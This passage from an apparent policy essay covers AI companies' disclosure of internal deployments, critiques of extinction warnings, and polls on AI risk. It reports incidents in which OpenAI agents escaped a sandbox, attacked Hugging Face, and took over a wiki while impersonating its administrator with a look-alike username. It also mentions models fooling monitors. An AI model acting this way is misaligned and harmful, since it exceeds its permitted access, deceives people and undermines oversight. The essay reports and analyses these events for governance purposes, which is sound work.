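A year later Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, worked out in more detail what such disclosures should contain. They covered any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. Apollo's definition of internal deployment covered only systems reserved for the developer, so a model could escape it on the day of its release while doing the same work as before. The newer scheme has four categories:

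| Category | What a company might disclose | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones, and how much computing power they use | Competitors could infer its research strategy and speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | It could reveal valuable working methods or attract regulators |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to avoid detection |
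| Governance | Which uses it forbids, who has access, and how staff report incidents | It could expose weak internal rules |

Companies that found the whole list too much could begin with four items: the worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, the safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues wanted a new report at least every 90 days, and sooner after any significant change. They wrote for outsiders, but a security engineer would also find the first item useful.

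California already requires some reporting of this kind. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they do this and send the state a summary of their assessments every quarter. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act provides for similar confidential summaries.

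The same researchers found that SB 53 doesn't specify which facts about internal models a company must report or make public, and doesn't require an outside evaluator to check them. A company could perhaps comply with a few general paragraphs. Nothing in their account of the law suggests that the company's own staff would see the summaries.

Quarterly reports are also slow. If a company files one every 13 weeks, starts using a new model on a random date and announces it six weeks later, as with Mythos, a filing date would fall before the announcement only 46% of the time (six in 13). Otherwise, state officials would hear about the model when everyone else did, unless the company told them sooner or had an incident to report.

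### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

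The signatories warned that automated research might speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

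OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement. Anthropic told Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the article appeared. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes a fuller response from OpenAI, in which the company placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more urgent in a podcast interview published on the day of the letter, suggesting that the world might have to slow development to give society time to adapt.

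The people who signed the letter did not necessarily agree on much else. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge". An employee who had kept her worries to herself could see that her company's chief scientist had signed.

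The letter is relevant to disclosure because a slowdown would be worth little if nobody could check it. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify whether a slowdown is really happening. If a company stopped launching products while its best model went on designing the next one, inspectors who watched only public releases could miss it. To detect this, they would need to know how much work the internal models do and how much computing power they use, which belong to the first two categories in the table. The letter is weaker support for telling all staff, because its signatories wanted new tools for governments and did not ask for wider access to test results inside their own companies.

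### Rivals, attackers and tiered disclosure

When a company tells the public something, it also tells competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can disclose in tiers. The public would get a general or redacted summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details through the kind of secure channel that auditors use in other industries. The company could release some facts after a delay. The researchers add that a company can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without revealing a weakness, but should only outline the particular monitors that catch the model misbehaving.

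This is a good answer for attackers. A hacker learns very little from reading that a company monitors its models, and would need the details that go only to the upper tier. Rivals are harder, because a general fact may be all they want. Charnock and colleagues accept that news of a big shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to do the same. If a vaguer public summary wouldn't solve the problem, they suggest giving such figures to regulators or to third parties who sign confidentiality agreements. The public would then lose one of the better signs of how fast a company is automating its research.

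Information restricted to the upper tier can leak too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They accessed the model rather than a confidential report about it, but a report is easier to pass on.

Tiered disclosure also relies on the company's honesty. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate the danger in a report, and that outsiders without access to the internal models can't easily check it. They expect a written record to discourage this, because regulators could later compare it with what happened. After they submitted their paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.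 That is a much better check than a written summary, but it depended on the companies' agreement. For now, the companies would also decide which facts go into which tier.

Another weakness is that a duty to disclose bad findings may discourage a company from looking for them. Confidential reviews reduce this problem by letting a regulator learn of a failed test without the press finding out. They can't remove it, because the regulator may also object, and the company can avoid that by not running the test.

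The tiers are also designed for outsiders. An ordinary employee would get the public summary unless her company made separate arrangements, so an evaluator at METR or an official in Sacramento could know more about a model than the engineer who works with it. Anthropic's promise to give regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted Risk Report partly fills this gap, but those reports come out only every three to six months. A short notice on the day internal use begins would reach people when they need it. A notice sent to thousands of people might leak, but Anthropic let its staff use Mythos for six weeks before the announcement, and a page on what the evaluators had seen the model do would probably have added little to the risk.

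## The case that extinction warnings mislead

Sceptics doubt that AI poses a serious danger of human extinction, whereas people who want companies to disclose more about their models assume there is a serious danger to disclose. Sceptics think a company that never briefs its sales or security staff on extinction is exercising ordinary judgement and hiding nothing. Some think the warnings work as advertising. Others expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, or doubt that today's methods can produce human-level AI.

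### A speculative danger

AI has never come close to killing everyone, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. The usual argument is instead that AI will improve itself at great speed, become far more capable than people, and turn out to have goals that are lethal to them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes this argument as it appears in two publications from that year, one of them co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo.

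If a sceptic gives each of the three steps a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. At 50% for each step, it is 12.5%, in the same range as the estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so two people can accept the same argument and differ more than a hundredfold on the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy.

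A salesperson can do little with a number like that except repeat it to customers. A security engineer who spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time to check who can access the model weights. A sceptical manager could reasonably leave the subject out of staff training.

Only a manager who is sceptical of the risk can use this defence. Dario Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, and his company, Anthropic, has described the risk to its investors, so it could hardly tell its staff that the subject was too speculative to mention. The defence also justifies withholding only the general argument about extinction. A manager who thinks extinction is science fiction still has no reason to hide a failed containment test from the engineer who maintains the containment.

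### Fear as advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse the AI industry of using hype to hide exploitation and grabs for power. In a passage quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI*, they call "AI" itself "a marketing term", because sellers profit when buyers believe a product resembles a human being. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its "doomers" as two sides of the same coin. Both groups tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful.

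Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her saying the companies tell people to "look over here" while damaging the environment and exploiting workers. Technology leaders answered that they were only warning people about an inevitable future.

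The attack on Hugging Face did not change the two critics' minds. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they put OpenAI's "cyber incident" in quotation marks and accused some media outlets of helping Sam Altman promote the idea that the singularity, a point of runaway technological change, had already arrived. In November they attacked "'AI safety' grifters" who had gotten leading Democrats to listen to them.

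In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to hack, set them an impossible task and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring them. She argued that calling the agents "rogue" excuses the company and makes its models look unstoppable. Nuclear reactors can also run out of control, she said, not because they are intelligent but "because we were negligent." She added that cybersecurity experts were the people least alarmed by the event.

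Khlaaf may well be right that negligence was the cause, but that is not reassuring when the company's models can break into other companies. The technology columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar point in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He wrote that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them.

### AI as an ordinary technology

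In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argued that its largest effects would take decades. They distinguished between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. A company can invent a method in months, but a hospital may need years to find out whether a product is safe. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

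Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned whole factories around them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If change comes this slowly, governments and companies have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore preferred resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, to drastic measures against a superintelligence that might never exist. They thought such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

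The argument is weaker for models in internal use. The two wrote in their 2025 essay that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during development, before any customer had used them. AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than hospitals adopt AI. Anthropic, for example, lets Claude write most of its code.

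In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agreed with the security experts' main point, that known methods of control would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But they said old security methods would not be enough for future agents, and called for more research into controlling them. In 2025 they had written that keeping control of AI required no technical breakthroughs. They still hoped that control could keep pace with capability if companies and governments invested in it, and they wanted companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

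Their position gives a company little excuse to keep security staff uninformed, whether or not those staff believe in superintelligence. Narayanan also said in the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them.

### Doubts about current methods

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that this does not give them a reliable understanding of the world, and that making them larger will not fix the problem. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that human-level AI will need systems that learn how the physical world works and can plan in it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* names both men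 among the critics of scaling. It reports that leading models from early 2026 invented facts 3% to 8% of the time on general factual questions, and as much as 50% of the time on complex reasoning.

If these critics are right, a warning that human-level AI is a few years away misleads people about the date, but the danger may still be real. A researcher can think that language models are a dead end and still fear whatever replaces them. *Russell's Teapot* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the industry insiders who now share the critics' doubts, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

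The Hugging Face attack alarmed Marcus. In an interview with Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he accepted that the systems were getting more powerful and said that OpenAI had "really screwed up". One agent had written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and nobody was checking for messages like that. Marcus thinks the agents' lack of understanding is part of the danger, because a company can't just tell them not to steal passwords and expect them to grasp what that means. OpenAI's models also found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which showed how much a model can do without human-level intelligence.

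### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Bender's complaint that extinction talk distracts people is at least partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

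The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but those who read them worried no less about present harms than other participants did. This is evidence against the claim that extinction stories distract people from present harms. All groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

A sample of this size would probably have revealed a large distraction effect. The experiments are weaker evidence about the slow effect of reading such stories every week for years, because the participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. They were also members of the public, who can worry about two things at once without having to choose between them. A newspaper editor has limited space on the front page, and a regulator with few inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of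 research on treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Extinction warnings may also do little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. A company that wants its staff to take AI risk seriously might therefore do better to start with something other than extinction.

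### Testing the marketing charge

The strong form of the marketing charge is that executives don't believe their own warnings. If so, their private messages should be calmer than their public ones, but most of the available messages are not. In September 2017, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk might become the dictator himself. The email became public only years later, through Musk's lawsuit, so it is unlikely to have been written as marketing. Anthropic's staff likewise told each other that Jacob Coxon's public warning was what they had all been saying.

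Altman said in 2015, about six months before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", according to Cointelegraph's *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* (2026). He had no model to sell then, but the remark suggests that he saw both the danger and the business opportunity, and a sincere person can still exaggerate for financial gain.

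The charge that warnings are a commercial tool fits the companies' lobbying better. If it is true, we would expect companies to support rules that burden their rivals and resist rules that burden themselves. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The next year the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Ella Markianos notes in Platformer that OpenAI has reportedly lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. She adds that Anthropic has also sought restrictions on open models, although Amodei denies wanting to ban them all. Such restrictions would weaken competitors, but the companies' concern about safety could still be sincere, since a company can't withdraw an open model after someone misuses it.

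Some of the companies' lobbying clearly doesn't fit this argument. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that now applies to it. Khlaaf said she had never seen these companies propose regulation as strict as the nuclear industry's, but in May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear plants. They also asked governments to exempt less capable models, which included everything OpenAI was then selling.

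Delayed releases are harder to interpret. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have called the episode a publicity stunt ever since. The August 2026 pause in some of OpenAI's training is harder to explain as publicity, because it stopped the company's own researchers from working. Even so, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory attributing calls for a slowdown to a wish to spend less on a race nobody can win. If quick releases and long delays both count as marketing, no release date could disprove the marketing explanation.

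If AI companies profit from fear, they should be quick to announce frightening incidents. Moody (2026), in Techdirt, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One agent imitated the administrator's username by swapping a Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Yet OpenAI had apparently known about this for months without disclosing it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack on Hugging Face to the unreleased research prototype, so that attack could not advertise a coming product either.

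It could still advertise the company. On a podcast on 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be "awesome for the world" (quoted in Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). This is good evidence for a weaker charge, which Newton also considers more plausible, that a company may truly fear its models and still describe a security failure in a way that flatters them. An employee who learns about incidents mainly from such statements may be impressed by the model and unaware of the missing safeguards.

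### Who should check the companies' claims

Sceptics and advocates of disclosure agree that outsiders should not have to take an AI company's word for any of this. Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear plants, wants governments to require independent audits in which the company chooses neither the auditor nor the evidence. Marcus wants binding standards of good practice, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. On the other side of the extinction debate, Kokotajlo wants thousands of outside researchers to have access to internal models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Forlini (2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*) that the company should share "far more details" of the Hugging Face attack so that others could learn from it.

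Existing checks fall short. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, but Khlaaf objected that it gave METR the agents' messages and written reasoning without the system logs. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Khlaaf thought the messages might imitate hackers' forums from the early 2000s, and wanted to see what data OpenAI had trained the agents on and what it had rewarded them for. An auditor with the logs and training records could test both interpretations.

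## What the public knows and believes

Pollsters ask about AI and extinction in at least four ways. They ask whether people have heard the warnings, whether they think extinction is possible or likely, whether it worries them, and whether it matters more to them than other issues, such as the price of food. The American figures from 2026 range from 6% to 73%, and a newspaper can report any of them as what the public thinks about AI risk.

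### Hearing, believing, worrying and caring

Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans whether they had followed the news, in a poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured Americans' worry, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives that poll's dates and sample. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll in which the magazine The Argument asked American voters how likely extinction was and which issues they cared about most.

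| What the question measured | Poll, with 2026 dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard | Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults | 69% had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown |
| Thinking it likely | The Argument, 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct |
| Being worried | Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
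| Ranking it as important | The Argument, 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | 6% put AI among their top two issues |

The first figure only roughly measures how many people have heard about the dispute. Someone who saw one headline could say she had followed the news, and a person can know that companies want to slow down without knowing that some of their staff fear extinction. People also overrate their own knowledge. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, while in March only 45% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a great deal or a good amount. Still, the public has clearly heard a lot about the dispute. A salesperson at an AI company reads the same news as everyone else, so if she had missed it by late September, she would have been in a minority of Americans. None of these questions covered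 test results for a particular model.

Most surprisingly, expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated it as a priority. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. These shares are approximate because of rounding.

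One explanation is that the danger seems far away. In April 2023, 51% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% expected it within ten. A voter who thinks AI will end humanity in 2400 can reasonably care more about paying rent now. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people feel it in their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Many respondents also may not believe their answers in the way they believe everyday facts, such as when their rent is due.

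People who fear AI still use it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably become too advanced for people to control. In the same survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

### How the wording changes the figure

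On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But two earlier questions in the survey, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", might have frightened people.

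YouGov therefore repeated the poll a few days later with 1,000 citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the other question after the one on extinction. It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking how worried people were, and let those who called this impossible skip the second question. It also listed AI beside eight other possible causes, from nuclear weapons to an alien invasion. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totalling 46%.

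The repeat survey is good evidence that the earlier questions had not inflated the result. It is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the central question hardly changed. AI came fifth of the nine causes listed, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Only 43% of respondents were concerned when asked early on about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. Apparently, people worry more when a named cause makes the end easier to imagine.

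Pollsters get much higher figures when they ask whether AI *could* be a threat. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for regulation, found in 2023 that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 86% thought it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The group's aims probably don't explain these figures, since pollsters that don't campaign on AI get similar results with similar wording. Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that May in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, and Quinnipiac's 73% also comes from a "could" question. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand should still answer yes to all of these questions.

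"Concerned" is ambiguous too. A mother may be very concerned about a car crash on the school run even if she thinks one extremely unlikely. When people tell a pollster that they are very concerned about extinction, some are probably describing how bad it would be, and others how likely they think it is.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup's poll, 39% said AI did more harm than good to society, but Gallup also let people say that it did equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that. When Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% wanted a pause, as reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted to slow development down, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful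 systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, which the London firm Public First ran from 13 to 15 September, also shows how much a headline can depend on which answers a journalist adds together. Asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none. The last two figures come from 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report of the poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, which adds the first three groups together. Including those who saw a very small risk raises the share who thought AI could destroy humanity to 78%, while counting only those who saw more than a moderate risk lowers it to 37%. The Express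 Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, when only 26% had chosen that answer.

Differences in wording don't obviously explain every gap between polls. The Yahoo survey found twice as many people who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity as The Argument did seven months later. Yahoo's sample was 1,770 adults, interviewed online by YouGov in late October 2025 according to Android Central, while The Argument polled only registered voters. "Destroy humanity" may also sound milder than extinction, since a ruined civilisation would count. These differences don't seem enough to explain a twofold gap, so it would be unwise to rely on either number alone.

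### YouGov's series since 2023

Comparing answers to the same question over time is the safest way to see whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare. YouGov's question on the end of the human race is one of the few it has asked repeatedly.

| When | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
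| 3 April 2023 (YouGov) | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 (YouGov) | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 (YouGov) | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 (MarketingProfs) | 1,110 adults | 36% |

The May 2023 statement on extinction came out between the second and third of these polls. The figure went down slightly between those polls, and a year later it was down by ten points, which suggests that the warning from company leaders did not have a large and lasting effect. Perhaps people got used to ChatGPT, or the warnings became less convincing when nothing terrible happened.

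A YouGov poll later in 2025 found that concern about extinction had risen again since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If moderates fall somewhere in between, about half of all Americans are now worried, not far above the April 2023 level.

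Pew Research Center has a longer series of surveys, which ask about AI in daily life and not about extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, in which 52% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 37% in 2021, reached 52% by 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. Only adults under 30 have become steadily more worried in the last two years, from 39% in 2024 to 55%. Their worry may have little to do with extinction, as 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

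### After the warnings of September 2026

Several of the polls above followed within three weeks of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, but most of them had no earlier result to compare with. Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% don't measure a change in opinion, because neither pollster's earlier figures on the same question are known.

Neither of the two possible comparisons shows a jump. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, so the 53% in late September is not an increase. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. If the August sample was about as large, even a difference of nearly four points could be due to chance.

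Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The rise among liberals in YouGov's extinction series could also be recent, but the series covers three years and the rise may have begun long before Coxon resigned. The evidence suggests only that general attitudes to AI barely changed in the first three weeks, and that belief in extinction may have changed among some groups.

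It is unknown whether AI became a more important issue. The Argument asked its question in early June, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the 6% may be badly out of date. The last of these polls ended on 27 September, so none of them could measure reactions to Anthropic's prospectus in October or the Axios report on unreleased models in November.

People's idea of the danger may also differ from the one Coxon described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, though most people worried about both. A company that briefed the public only on loss of control would be addressing the danger that worries people less.

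### Britain and other countries

YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. By the middle of 2023 it had risen to 17%, while no other cause had gained in those 15 months (YouGov, 2023). ChatGPT came out and the statement on extinction made headlines during that time, so it is impossible to tell which of the two caused the rise. More than four in five people still did not choose AI, but because they could pick only three causes, some of them may have considered it likely and ranked others higher.

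Politico's September survey covered 12,407 adults in six countries. The Russian report gives the shares who see a danger as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. That label is almost certainly a mistake, because the American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause in development, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. If the figures measure support for a pause, Americans are fairly typical of rich Western countries. Respondents in Spain seem to be the most relaxed, with 39.8% in favour of continuing development. These figures can't be generalised to China or India, where far more people live and where governments and newspapers talk about AI differently.

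### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans trust the people who issue the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, so it measures trust in the companies that build the models only indirectly.

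Public distrust of AI companies predates this summer's events. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. When CBS News (2026) asked in May why the companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought they also had better motives, such as advancing medicine.

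Many Americans appear to distrust AI executives but still think their warnings are sincere. In a Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believe that the technology could destroy humanity, and 26% thought such warnings were marketing, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders. If both polls are accurate, at least about a quarter of Americans hold both views.

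In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Yet 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The public would probably believe an auditor chosen by neither the company nor its critics more readily than it would believe either of them.

### What moves opinion

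People who say they know more about AI, or who use it more, tend to be more worried about it. In late 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In YouGov's April 2023 repeat, the figure was 63% among frequent users of AI tools and 37% among people who never used them. Information might cause worry, but age could explain much of the pattern, because young people use AI more and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to fear extinction from AI.

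None of the polls above asked people where they first heard that AI might cause extinction, or whether they had heard it from a company, a journalist or a colleague. Pew found that 13% of Americans use chatbots to get news and that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some people will therefore have read about the dangers of AI in text that an AI company's model wrote, and there is no measure of how this affects what they believe.

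The effects of company statements, incidents and resignations are equally hard to separate, because anyone who answered a pollster in late September had been exposed to the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. In the experiments that tested whether headlines about extinction distract people, such headlines raised concern about catastrophe for at least a few minutes, but the experiments did not compare one messenger with another. A researcher could do that cheaply by giving one random group a company's risk statement, another an account of the Hugging Face attack and a third Coxon's resignation thread, and then asking all of them The Argument's two questions again a month later.

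## What researchers, other employees and security staff know

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Surveys can't confirm this even for researchers at AI companies, because most respondents work at universities. There is far less evidence about the sales staff, office managers and security engineers who make up much of the workforce at a frontier AI company.

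### Belief and worry among AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the latest survey. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

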